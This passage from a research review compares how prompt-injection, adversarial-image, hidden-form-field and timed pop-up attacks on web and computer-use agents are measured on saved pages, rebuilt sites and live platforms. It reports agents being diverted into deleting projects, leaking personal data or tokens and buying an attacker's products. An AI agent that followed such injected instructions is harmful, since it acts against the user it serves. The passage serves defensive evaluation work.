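UI-TARS is the most vulnerable model in the first column but the safest in the last. Its runs tended to end in wrong clicks or repeated actions. EvoCUA often kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and Aguvis often wrote explanations or broken fragments of commands. Over half of the 122 completed attacks were on Qwen3.5-4B, so the overall rate of 20.3% depends heavily on which five models were tested.

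The definition of success changes from column to column, which is one reason the fall from 84.5% to 20.3% should not be read as the difference between a static test and a live one. It is also unclear whether the first column comes from live runs. Liu and colleagues include it among their results for 600 online cases, and their scoring rules apply it to the responses recorded in those cases, but elsewhere they call the same measure offline. They also describe failures in which the model produced the attacker's text on saved screenshots but only clicked somewhere on the page in the live run. The live response in those cases could not have contained the full command, so it should have counted as a failure on the first measure if they had scored the live run.

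If the text rate was measured offline, the fall from 84.5% to 47.0% reflects both the change from saved screenshots to a live browser and the software's rejection of badly formed commands. If it was measured online, the fall reflects only the rejected commands. The fall from 47.0% to 20.3% does not have this ambiguity, because both figures come from live runs. Of the outputs that the software accepted as the intended action, 43% changed the computer. The rest failed for reasons such as typing into the wrong window or entering an incomplete command.

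Even the 20.3% may be too high for many uses, because all four user tasks required the agent to open a terminal, which was also the first step of every attack. An agent comparing hotel prices has no reason to open a terminal, so the patch would have to make it start a different kind of activity. The 600 cases do not show how often that would work.

### The same patches on familiar and rearranged pages

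In October 2026, Han, Li and colleagues published the missing comparison in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They tested patches both on the page layouts used to train them and on rearranged versions. They used 13 public websites for shopping, accommodation, home services and tutoring, and counted an attack as a success only when the browser carried out the attacker's click.

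The agents in this study choose from a labelled list of the elements on a page, and the attacker wants them to choose the attacker's own product or profile. When the layout changes, the product's label can change too. If it moves from number 3 to number 7, a patch that always makes the model answer "click 3" will lead the agent to select someone else's product. Han and colleagues built an attack called WebMirage that trains on rearranged pages and updates the label each time. It also trains only on the part of the model's answer that the agent's software uses.

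The table gives each method's average over 20 combinations of website type and model, weighted equally, for an agent called SeeAct.

| Method | Layout from training | Rearranged page |
|---|---|---|
| Patch trained on one screenshot | 13.9% | 1.2% |
| Chameleon, adapted to this task | 16.0% | 6.6% |
| WebMirage | 88.4% | 84.4% |

The single-screenshot patch lost about nine-tenths of its success when the page changed, while WebMirage lost about a twentieth. The loss depends on how the attacker trained the patch, so no single correction factor can convert a fixed-page ASR into a changing-page ASR.

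Han and colleagues also separated the effects of position and surroundings, using 420 shopping tasks in which exactly four products matched the user's request. When the position was fixed, WebMirage's ASR was 97.4% with one new neighbouring product and 91.4% with three. When the neighbours were fixed, ASR fell from 96.8% to 85.6% as the image moved further from its training position. When both varied, ASR was 80.0%. Position mattered more than surroundings here, but this patch had trained on both, and the single-screen MIP patches failed completely even when they stayed in place.

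The length of the required output also had a large effect on ASR. When Han and colleagues trained WebMirage on the model's whole answer, which averaged 88 tokens, the ASR on familiar layouts was 70.4%. When they trained only on the tokens that determined the click, fewer than ten on average, it rose to 91.9%. This fits the earlier arithmetic about long programs. Getting an agent to make one click is easier than getting it to produce 52 correct tokens in a row, so a test of the harder goal will give a lower ASR for the same agent.

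The middle row of the table is not a fair test of Chameleon. The original attack makes the agent open a web address that stays the same wherever the image appears. Han and colleagues changed the goal to clicking a fixed label, which stops being correct when the labels change, and allowed pixel changes only half as large as in the original study. On LLaVA-1.5, their version never exceeded 20% even on familiar layouts, while the original averaged 50.1% on changing pages. The MIP method similarly did much worse in the Chameleon study than in its own, so an older attack's score in a newer attack's paper is weak evidence of how well the older attack works.

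In WebMirage, the attacker needs the agent's code and the model's weights to make the patch, and success on unrelated model families was only 4.5% to 23.8%. The test included only tasks that the agent completed without the attack and in which it originally chose a different item. The image moved only between slots of similar size, such as those in a product grid, so the test covered a limited range of layouts.

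How a website processes an image can affect an attack's success as much as where the image appears on the page. To avoid harming real users, Han and colleagues replaced a picture inside their own browser, so the image never went through the site's own systems, including any compression applied to uploads. When they tested compression separately, a common JPEG setting lowered WebMirage's average from 91.9% to 75.2%. Chameleon may be more fragile. When Zhang and colleagues added slight random noise to the images on RedNote, its ASR fell from 60.8% to 11.8% on LLaVA and from 26.4% to 1.1% on OS-Atlas. WebMirage's was still 81.4% with noise of the same strength.

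Testers can misjudge the risk on both familiar and rearranged pages. A fixed layout inflates the ASR of a brittle patch, because the patch relies on details that will not be there in use. The single-screenshot patch had an ASR almost 12 times as high on the familiar layout as on the rearranged page. But a tester who switched to rearranged pages and kept using the same patch would measure 1.2% and might decide that the agent was safe, even though WebMirage hijacked the same agent in 84.4% of cases on rearranged pages.

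## Cached pages and rebuilt websites: Mind2Web, WebArena and WASP

Rearranging a page shows whether an attack survives a new layout, but not what happens after the agent acts. A saved copy can't respond, so the test ends once the agent has clicked or typed. The agent can go further on a rebuilt website, where it might delete a project or change an email address, or get lost before it does.

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) attacked web agents on saved pages and stole personal details in up to 70% of single steps. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used rebuilt websites. Their attacks diverted agents from the user's task in 17% to 86% of cases, but no agent completed the attacker's task in more than 17%. *WASP* argues that the agents looked safe largely because they were too weak to finish the attack. Agents have become much more capable since then, so this argument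 needs checking against newer results.

### How far an agent can go

Mind2Web is a collection of 2,350 tasks that people wrote for 137 real websites, with saved copies of the pages and a record of every step. Researchers show the agent one saved page, the task and the steps already taken, and ask for the next action. The agent gets credit only if it picks the recorded element and performs the recorded action on it.

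An attack on these pages can therefore be tested only at a single step. The tester puts the agent on the right page, even if the agent would not have reached it by itself, and never learns what the agent would have done next.

On WebArena's rebuilt sites, testers can let an attack run to its end and then inspect the site to see what changed. But WebArena has only four websites for its 812 tasks, according to *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026). They include a shop, a discussion forum and a copy of GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. Testers can't use them to test an attack that depends on an airline's booking form or a bank's login page.

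### Live sites and scores that go out of date

Live websites offer variety and whole tasks, but they change. When Xue and colleagues sampled 650 Mind2Web tasks for their 2025 study, 47% could no longer be completed or had an outdated record of the correct steps. Their own benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They promised to replace tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty, so scores from different dates can come from slightly different tests. They also left out sites with strong protection against bots, which an agent in everyday use would sometimes encounter.

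In 2025, human reviewers judged that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed 56.3%. Four other agents completed between 28% and 31%. These scores were surprising because agents had reached nearly 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark.

Xue and colleagues attributed that drop to WebVoyager's easier tasks, its small range of websites and an automatic judge that often disagreed with people. A very simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result completed 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager also uses live sites, so the drop doesn't come from moving from saved pages to live ones.

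The 2025 scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 92.8% for that model on Online-Mind2Web, and Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports 98% for the best agents on 52 office tasks done from screenshots alone. Small differences between such scores mean little, because testers use different judges. On Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, an agent called Navigator has 78.7% from human reviewers and 64.7% from an automatic judge. The software around the model also matters. Princeton's page on *SeeAct*, an older agent design, lists only 42.33% with GPT-5.

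These are relevant to attacks, although none of them are attack tests. A hijacked agent still has to carry out the attacker's task, which often takes several steps, and an agent that fails most of its user's tasks will probably fail many of the attacker's.

### EIA: one step on a saved page

Liao and colleagues assumed that the attacker can change the website's code, either as a dishonest developer or through a software library that the site's developers use. The attacker adds an invisible form field labeled as the right place for information such as the recipient's name. They tested this on 177 steps from Mind2Web in which the agent had to enter personal information. An attack succeeded if the agent typed the right information into the added field.

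The agent was SeeAct, which works in two stages. It looks at a screenshot and describes the next action, then uses the page's code to find the matching element. Because the added field was invisible, it could affect only the second stage.

With GPT-4V, the best version of the attack succeeded in 70% of steps when the added field came just above the real one in the page's code. It succeeded in 25% when the added field came just below the real one, and in 4% when it was at the bottom of the page. An attacker who controls the code can choose the position, so 70% is a reasonable estimate of this attacker's success rate. In contrast, the fixed positions used to test some image patches inflated their measured success.

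The restriction to one step is harder to correct for, because it both inflates and deflates the measured rate. Suppose an agent reaches the booking form in half of its tasks, the form asks for three personal details, and the attack has an independent 30% chance of stealing each. The attack then steals at least one detail in 66% of visits to the form (1 − 0.7³) and in 33% of tasks, which is close to the single-step rate of 30%. If a better agent reaches the form in 90% of tasks, the risk per task rises to 59%, but the single-step rate is still 30%.

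Saved pages also make it hard to tell whether the user would notice a theft. Liao and colleagues checked the step after each theft and found that the agent usually carried on as normal. But the agent had typed the name into the wrong field, and a saved page can't reject a form. A live site might have rejected it because the real field was empty, and the agent might then have filled in that field, stopped or told the user.

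Liao and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable, but their results don't show that better models are easier to fool. Their three models chose the correct action in 10%, 55% and 78% of steps without an attack, and the highest ASR for each was 16%, 49% and 70%. For the two stronger models, the attack worked about nine-tenths as often as the normal step did. Better models may have higher ASRs because the theft counts only if the agent types the right information, which they do more often.

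A more basic objection, raised by Evtimov and colleagues, is that someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect customers' card numbers without hijacking an agent. Liao and colleagues accept that ordinary web attacks can steal what people type into a form, but reply that an agent also knows the user's full request, such as a complete travel plan, which no one would type into the page. When they tried to steal the full request, the invisible field never worked, because SeeAct had already decided from the clean screenshot what to type. With a faintly visible field, the ASR reached 16% on GPT-4V and stayed at zero on the other two models. The relevant figure for the risk specific to agents is therefore 16% rather than 70%.

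### WASP: starting an attack and finishing it

The attacker in WASP has much less power. The test uses rebuilt versions of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, where the attacker is an ordinary user who can write posts, issues and comments but can't change the page around them. Evtimov and colleagues wrote 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account, and checked that each was possible on the site. They paired every goal with two easy user tasks, such as commenting on a post or upvoting it, and with two ways of delivering the attacker's instructions, for a total of 84 cases.

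WASP scored each case twice. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and decided whether the attack had diverted it from the user's task. Fixed rules checked the site's final state to see whether the attacker's goal had been met (end-to-end success). The table compares both rates with the share of ordinary WebArena tasks each agent completed on the same two sites when not under attack.

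| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal met | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, page text | 34.5% | 2.4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, page text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, page text and screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% | 14% |
| o1, page text | 58.3% | 15.5% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, screenshot | 58.3% | 6.0% | 2% |

The highest rates came from another version of the o1 agent, which had its operating instructions in a different part of the prompt. The attacks diverted it in 85.7% of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 16.7%.

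It helps to split the end-to-end ASR into three parts:

ASR = P(agent reaches the injection) × P(it starts the attacker's task, once there) × P(it finishes, once started)

WASP sends the agent straight to the page with the injection, so the first probability is close to 1. For the more vulnerable o1 agent, the probability of starting the attack is 85.7%, and the probability of finishing it once started is about 19%. If that agent had finished every attack it started, its ASR would have been 85.7%. Evtimov and colleagues express this worry when they call the gap between that rate and the actual ASR "security through incompetence".

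The table supports their explanation only weakly. The o1 agent completed the most ordinary tasks and the most attacks, but the other four agents show no such pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5 completed 2% of the ordinary tasks but met the attacker's goal five times as often as the text-only GPT-4o agent, which completed 19%. The counts are also tiny, since 1.2% of 84 cases is one case.

The runs provide better evidence. Evtimov and colleagues hand-labelled one GPT-4o agent's actions for all 21 goals. In nearly half, its first action after reading the injection served the attacker. Later it often clicked on irrelevant things while its written reasoning still followed the attacker's plan, which does look like incompetence. But sometimes it went back to the user's task. That was not for lack of skill, so a more skilled agent would not necessarily finish the attack.

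The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. WASP puts the attacker's goal either in the page's text or in a web address, with instructions in the text to open that address. On the more vulnerable o1 agent, the web address method diverted the agent more often (97.6% against 73.8%) but achieved the attacker's goal less often (9.5% against 23.8%).

In the main results, the attacker also knows what the user has asked for and can mention it in the injection. In a comparison using agents that had been warned about injections, removing this knowledge cut the diversion rate from 22.6% to 7.1% for GPT-4o and from 50.0% to 32.1% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The lower figures are more realistic for an attacker who posts something on a public forum and waits for any agent to read it.

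### Capable agents on the same benchmark

Later results don't show WASP's end-to-end rate climbing towards its diversion rate as agents improved, which should have happened if incompetence had been their only protection.

In some tests, agents were still often diverted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that WASP's injections diverted a basic agent in 36.1% to 61.1% of cases on the forum and 14.6% to 29.2% on GitLab, depending on the model. The paper counts every diverted agent as a successful attack, which is a sensible precaution when testing a defence, but its figures can't show how many agents finished the attacker's task.

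*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) measured end-to-end success in October 2026. It adapted 42 tasks from WASP and added two sets with different kinds of injection. In one set, adapted from the RedTeamCUA benchmark, the injection claims that a harmful action is a necessary part of the user's task. In the other, the injection swaps in a false detail, such as the address of a lookalike colleague. The table gives the ASR for agents with no added defence. For Qwen, an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs, while GPT-5.6-Luna had one run per task.

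| Task set | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from WASP (42 tasks) | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Harmful action presented as necessary (65 tasks) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| False detail swapped in (78 tasks) | 43.6% | 38.5% |

Both agents were competent. While under attack, they completed 82% and 98% of the user's tasks in the WASP set, and they carried out more than a third of the attacks in the other two sets. Some of WASP's goals take several steps, so a lack of skill may still account for a few failed attacks, but it is no longer a good general explanation for an attack success rate of 5% or 7%.

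A more likely explanation for a low attack success rate (ASR) is the user's task. An agent can post a prescribed comment on a GitLab issue without reading the issue, so it may never process the injection. A low ASR on the original tasks may therefore reflect the task more than the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) identifies this weakness and replaces the task with one where the right comment depends on the content of the issue. It also replaces WASP's conspicuous default issue title, "A note from a gentleman thief".

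Some capable agents may also be genuinely harder to fool. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their hardest tasks on Claude Opus 5 with its standard safety filters, and it completed all ten user tasks and resisted every attack. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two of the ten, both times sending a sales report to an impostor. Ten tasks are too few to show much, since an agent with a true ASR of 25% would resist ten independent attacks about one time in eighteen. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* compares six models more broadly, and its attacks worked on 13% of tasks for GPT-5 and 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Skill at ordinary tasks and resistance to injections can evidently improve together, but they may not.

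A low end-to-end rate has several possible causes, and testers need to look at the runs to tell them apart. For this reason, *MUZZLE* (2026), a system that searches for new attacks on web agents, counts started and finished attacks separately. It lists the model's safety training, the model's ability and limits in the environment as possible causes of unfinished attacks. Because WASP's fixed attacks rarely succeeded, *ceLLMate* (2025) uses scripts that carry out the 12 GitLab goals directly, as if an attacker had taken complete control of the agent. This is a good way to test a defence that blocks harmful actions, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would be hijacked.

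### Reaching the injection

WASP places the agent on the page with the injection, whereas a real agent has to reach that page first. *Who Pays the Price?* measured how much this matters with StakeBench, a benchmark that uses WebArena's rebuilt shop and limits attackers to text that ordinary reviewers and sellers can write. Across two agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate for indirect injections ranged from 41.7% to 68.6%.

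In one experiment, the researchers changed only where the agent, BrowserUse, started. The injection tried to make it buy a product the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started on the shop's home page and had to do the whole task, and in 97.2% when it started at the injection. The researchers concluded from the run records that the difference came from agents that failed before they saw the injection. If so, the agent reached the injection in roughly 73% of full runs (70.8 divided by 97.2).

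They therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on the threat to more capable agents, which will get lost less often. That holds only if a more capable agent is just as easy to persuade once it reaches the injection. An agent that always reached the injection but followed it half the time would have an ASR of 50%, well below the supposed lower bound.

StakeBench also varied how well the injection fitted what the user had asked for:

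| What the injection asks for | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| A product of the kind the user wanted | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| A different kind of product | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.6% | 27.8% |

When the attacker's product was of the right kind, the agents still finished the user's task in most runs, so the user might notice nothing wrong. The results also suggest that WASP's rates are low partly because it pairs user and attacker goals that have little to do with each other, such as upvoting a post and deleting a whole project. A fixed list of such pairs will produce a lower ASR than an attacker would achieve by choosing a goal close to the user's own.

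The rating attached to a malicious review affected the attack's success against GPT-5 but not against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers paired a review meant to make the agent cancel an order with either a matching low rating or a contradictory high one. The contradictory rating lowered the ASR against GPT-5 from 55.6% to 19.4%, while the ASR against Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at 86.1%. This offers little protection in practice, because the person who writes the review also chooses the rating. But a tester who inserts hostile text into an existing review and keeps the old rating could measure a much lower ASR than a real attacker would achieve.

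### Whether agents recognise a test site

Rebuilt sites can contain signs that they are tests. Their web addresses may point to the tester's own machine, and their content may be years old or oddly sparse. An agent that noticed might become more careful, which would deflate the ASR, or might treat the situation as harmless and follow instructions it would otherwise refuse, which would inflate it.

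None of these studies measured either effect. To guard against the possibility, Seip and colleagues removed local web addresses and similar hints from the 65 tasks they adapted from RedTeamCUA, but they report no comparison with the hints left in. Running the same tasks both ways would take little effort, and until someone does it, the size and even the direction of any error are unknown.

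## Pages that change while the agent is deciding

WASP's rebuilt websites respond when an agent clicks, but they have no advertisers or other visitors to change a page while the agent is deciding. Commercial sites have both, and an attacker can time a change to redirect a click that the agent chose correctly. These timing attacks always have an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on a frozen page.

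### The gap between check and use

Jiang and colleagues found an example on the Forbes homepage, with no attacker involved. The agent reads the page and picks a spot to click so it can continue reading. While the model is still working, an advertisement loads over part of that spot. The agent's software then clicks where the model told it to, and the browser opens the advertiser's page. A person would probably notice the advertisement and wait, but the agent does not look at the page again before clicking.

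Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The term comes from operating systems, where a program might check that it has permission to open a file and then open it by name a moment later. If an attacker swaps the file in between, the program opens something it never checked. Operating systems let programmers combine some checks and uses into a single step. Browsers give an agent no general way to do this, because the agent cannot stop the page from changing before it acts.

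Let s_c be the state of the page when the agent observes it, and s_u its state when the action arrives. Let Bind(a, s) be the element or value that action a refers to when the page is in state s. The flaw occurs when

s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)

The second condition matters most. A clock ticking in the corner of the page changes the state, but a click on the "Continue" button still reaches that button. On the Forbes page, the target of the same click changed from the article to the advertisement. On a frozen page, the two states are identical, so the target can't change.

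The gap can last several seconds, far longer than a pop-up needs to appear. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. In *Mind the Gap*, Qian, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured averages of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds on five Android agents, depending on the agent and task.

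Agents that never look at a screen can have the same problem. In a different paper also called *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks based on AgentDojo's simulated tools. In 56 of them, an agent could check something with one tool call and rely on it in a later call, even though it might have changed in between. These 56 tasks are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

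### Ten agents on changing pages

Jiang and colleagues built a benchmark, DynWeb, to test three kinds of change. In the interface cases, something moves or covers the agent's target, such as a subscription pop-up over a link. In the data cases, a value changes. For example, the agent is allowed to spend up to $600 on a ticket, but the price rises from $500 to $700 after it has read the page. In the expiring cases, a one-time password or a CAPTCHA runs out before the agent submits it.

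The tests use nine custom pages that change on a fixed schedule and five cases on real sites. The real-site cases use rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google spreadsheet. The table shows how many cases each of ten open-source agents failed.

| Agents | What the agent reads | How it clicks | Interface (5 cases) | Data (7 cases) | Expiring (2 cases) |
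|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Page structure | By element | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| WebVoyager, Browser-Use | Structure and screenshot | By element | 0 each | 7 each | 2 each |
| Midscene | Structure and screenshot | By coordinates | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Six others, including sample agents from Anthropic and OpenAI | Screenshot | By coordinates | 5 each | 7 each | 2 each |

Overall, the agents failed in 125 of 140 combinations, or 89%. In the interface cases, the way an agent clicks matters more than what it reads. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at screen coordinates, and it failed all five of these cases, as did the agents that see only screenshots. An agent that clicks by element identifies the button to the browser, so the click usually follows the button if it moves and fails if it disappears. Clicking by element doesn't help when the right button stays in place and the price beside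 it changes.

DynWeb counts every mismatch as a failure, even a harmless one such as reporting a Bitcoin price that is a few seconds out of date, so the 89% is not the chance that an attacker will hijack an agent. An expired password stops the agent from logging in but does not make it act for an attacker. The relevant figures for misdirected clicks are 35 failures in 35 interface combinations for the seven agents using coordinates, and none in 15 for the three using elements.

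The attacker in this study controls the whole website but must keep it working normally for people. A seller on Amazon or an advertiser with one fixed slot has much less control and may be unable to put anything over another button.

*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares results on the same tasks with the page paused while the agent was thinking and with the page still running. In one task, the agent had to click a balloon drifting across the screen at 8 pixels per second. The agent succeeded in all 100 trials when the page was paused and in none when the balloon kept moving, even though the click arrived before the deadline.

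In another condition, the agent received the same changing screenshots as in the live test, but an action that had been right at the start still counted as correct. The agent again succeeded every time, so the moving picture did not confuse it. Its click failed in the live test because the balloon had moved away from where the agent was aiming. These tasks involved no attacker, but a hijacked click can also fail or succeed because the page changed before it landed.

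### Looking again before acting

The obvious defence is to check the page again just before the action. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model generates its next action. If the monitor has recorded a relevant change by the time the action is ready, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

OpenAI's sample agent was run ten times on each of the 14 cases, and a case counted as a failure if any run failed. The agent failed all 14 cases without the monitor and none with it. A warning in the prompt about page changes made no measurable difference, since it didn't make the agent look at the page again. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

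An agent that cancels every action would also score zero, so the result should be reported with a measure of how much useful work the agent can still do. CoinMarketCap updates its Bitcoin price every few seconds. An agent that thinks for ten seconds would find a recorded change almost every time and might never be allowed to report the price. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates can cause unnecessary interruptions but do not report how often this happened.

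Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured this cost for Xu's similar defence in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*. It compares screenshots taken before and after the agent decides, and cancels the click if the area around the target or enough of the rest of the screen has changed. The defence lowered one agent's task success from 70.4% to 51.9% on live dashboards, and from 36.7% to 20.0% on tasks with brief notifications. There were only nine or ten tasks of each kind, but the reason for the drop is clear enough, because comparing pixels doesn't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

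The added time also depended on the setup. Xu reported less than 0.1 seconds per check, whereas Su and colleagues measured 1.4 seconds per checked click on their desktop tasks.

Which attacks the software can catch depends on what it checks. Xu assumed an attacker who could already run programs on the user's computer. The screenshot check stopped all 180 attacks that opened a new window on the screen, but almost none of those that placed an invisible layer over a web page. Monitoring the page's structure should detect the invisible layer but would miss another program's window.

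Even a perfect check leaves a short gap before the click, which Jiang and colleagues measured at about 0.13 seconds. They calculated that if the agent's thinking time is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 15 seconds, a single well-timed change has a 0.13/5, or 2.6%, chance of falling in that gap.

In practice, the attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one, about a tenth of the predicted rate. The model is simplified, since real thinking times are not spread evenly and the gap varies. A rate of 0.2% or 0.3% is low for one user, but a malicious site visited by 100,000 agents could still cause 200 to 300 misdirected clicks.

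### Pop-ups that the agent sees

A pop-up can also appear between two steps, so that the agent sees it in the next screenshot before it chooses its next action. *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested this on simulated Android phones. In one case, the user asks the agent to mark a photo as a favourite, and a box that looks like a system message invites it to share weekly photo highlights with strangers. The attack succeeds if the agent turns sharing on.

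In this attack, the agent sees the box before tapping it, so the attack does not depend on the gap between check and use. A tester could paste the same box into a saved screenshot and measure whether the agent accepts it. A frozen test can therefore give a positive ASR for a deceptive pop-up, but not for a pop-up that appears after the agent has decided where to click and before the click lands.

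The effect of warnings also fits this distinction. Telling GPT-4o to be cautious lowered the share of GhostEI-Bench cases with a complete attack from 30.0% to 19.1%, although partial attacks rose from 10.9% to 15.5%. A warning had no effect in DynWeb, where the harmful change came after the agent had looked at the page. A warning may help an agent judge what it can see, but it gives the agent no information about what has changed since it looked.

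GhostEI-Bench has 75 dynamic cases, in which pop-ups or text messages appear during the task, and 11 static cases, in which risky content is present from the start. Another 24 cases contain harmful requests from the user. Chen and colleagues report that the dynamic attacks had the highest success rates and the static ones were relatively ineffective. They show the rates for each group only in a chart without exact figures.

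The two groups differ in much more than timing, so comparing them doesn't show that a late arrival makes an attack more effective. The dynamic cases contain deceptive messages that try to make the agent do something, while the static cases contain sensitive information, such as a password in a note, and test whether the agent handles it carefully. There are also only 11 static cases, so a single result moves their rate by nine percentage points. A fair test of timing would use the same message and task, and vary only whether the message was there from the start.

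The published rates for whole models combine all three groups. GPT-5 had a vulnerability rate of 16.4%, and the other models and agent designs ranged from 40.0% to 56.3%. These rates include partial attacks and exclude cases where the agent failed for lack of skill. If those cases stay in the denominator, GPT-5's rate falls to 10.9% (12 of 110) and GPT-4o's falls from 54.9% to 40.9% (45 of 110).

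The timing of the pop-ups also varies less than the word "dynamic" suggests, because each one appears when the agent takes a preset action, such as opening an app. Every agent that takes that action therefore meets the attack at a comparable moment, but a real message could arrive earlier, later or after the task has finished.

### How often pages change in use

DynWeb's scheduled changes are also static test conditions, and small differences in the schedule can determine the result. In Chen and Wang's balloon task, the agent's original click succeeded in all 100 trials when the balloon moved at 2 pixels per second and in none at 4. At the lower speed, the balloon was still under the click when the click landed. A tester who chose only one speed could report either complete success or complete failure for the same agent.

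Where a change appears on the screen also matters. Xu placed a window where Claude usually clicked, and it caught the click in all 45 trials. The same window caught 57.8% of GPT-4o's clicks and none from Qwen3.6-plus, which aimed slightly lower. Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window for each model would succeed nearly every time. The zero for Qwen is probably another case of a fixed attack deflating the ASR.

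Su and colleagues provide some evidence of how often screens change without an attacker. They recorded the screen ten times a second during 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. With one agent, something on the screen changed noticeably between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. The area around the target changed in only 1.2% of actions aimed at a particular point. The 17.4% figure would greatly overstate the risk of a wrong click, since most changes happened away from the target.

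If each click independently carried a 1.2% risk of a change near its target, a task with 20 clicks would have a 21% chance of at least one such change (1 − 0.988^20). Not all of these changes would redirect the click. For example, a button may only change colour.

Changes near the target were much more common on DynaCU-Bench, a set of 100 tasks with moving or short-lived content. Li and Shi (2026) introduced the benchmark in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*. Su and colleagues used 49 of the tasks, including carousels, dashboards and games. When they removed the final check from their own agent system, the target area changed before 15.9% of aimed actions.

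Neither figure is a good estimate for the web as a whole. OSWorld consists mostly of desktop tasks in which little on the screen changes, and Li and Shi chose their tasks because the screen changes during them. Producing an estimate for shopping agents would require recording the online shops they visit, with adverts and pop-ups left on, and checking whether each change altered the target of the click.

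The right estimate also depends on who controls the timing. DynWeb's 100% failure rate among agents that click by coordinates is far too high for accidental changes, because it assumes that a harmful change always arrives while the agent is deciding. That assumption is much more reasonable for a malicious site owner, who can schedule the change to fall within those several seconds.

### Faster agents and earlier changes

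Agents that respond faster leave less time for the page to change. Chen and Wang built a controller called Chronotope that keeps a shorter history, makes fewer model calls and can update the position of a click without a new decision from the model. Its median response time was 85.5% lower than that of an older controller, Agent S3, when both used the same 27-billion-parameter model. With an eight-second deadline, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none, but both failed when the deadline was one second.

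Updating a click's coordinates can work better than asking the model for a new decision. When the balloon moved at 4 pixels per second, the original click always missed. Asking for a new decision also failed every time, because the balloon moved again before the model responded. Updating only the coordinates succeeded in all 100 trials. This method could not correct a decision that was itself out of date, such as an order to buy after a trading signal had changed to "sell".

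NightWatch, by Su and colleagues, adds a small model that monitors the screen while the main model works out its next action. The system can interrupt the main model when an important change appears, and a final check can discard a click whose target has gone. On the DynaCU-Bench tasks, the target area had changed in 3.6% of actions with the full system, compared with 15.9% without the final check. The system still could not help when the screen changed faster than the main model could produce an answer.

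If harmful changes occur at random times, cutting the gap between reading the page and clicking by 85.5% should cut the chance of a change during that gap by roughly the same proportion. But an attacker can make the change earlier. Suppose a pop-up always appears three seconds after the agent reads the page. An agent that clicks after five seconds is vulnerable, while the attack has an ASR of zero against one that clicks after two. A pop-up that appears after one second can work against both.

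Comparing agents at only one delay can therefore make a faster agent look safe even though an attacker could succeed just by changing the delay. Testers can avoid this by running the same attack with delays from a fraction of a second up to the agent's longest thinking time, and reporting the attack success rate at each delay.

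## Simulated tools compared with live GitHub workflows

A simulated tool can hide what happens after an agent acts, because no command runs on a real machine. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran the same attacks in three simulators and on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. One simulator nearly matched GitHub's overall attack success rate (ASR) but missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked there. The other two missed all 14.

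### An agent inside a workflow

Programmers keep a project's files on GitHub in a repository. Someone outside the project who wants to fix a bug can open a pull request, which is a proposed change with a written description. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists instructions for GitHub to follow when an event such as a pull request occurs. GitHub starts a temporary computer called a runner, copies the project and the proposed change onto it, and carries out the instructions.

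GitHub workflows used to run only fixed scripts, such as tests. Developers now also put AI agents in them to review pull requests, sort bug reports and fix failing tests. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 to OpenAI's and 1,600 to Google's.

These agents are exposed to indirect prompt injection because they read pull requests, which outsiders can write. Each agent holds an access token, which works like a temporary password for the repository, and can often run commands and post public comments. An attacker might want the agent to publish the token or approve a change that contains a security flaw.

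For each live run, the GitInject software creates a new public repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack and waits for GitHub to finish. It checks the repository for the attacker's intended result, such as a comment containing the token, then deletes the repository. A misleading review doesn't produce evidence that the software can check for in this way, so a language model judges those cases, and the researchers checked every reported verdict.

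### Three simulators and one live platform

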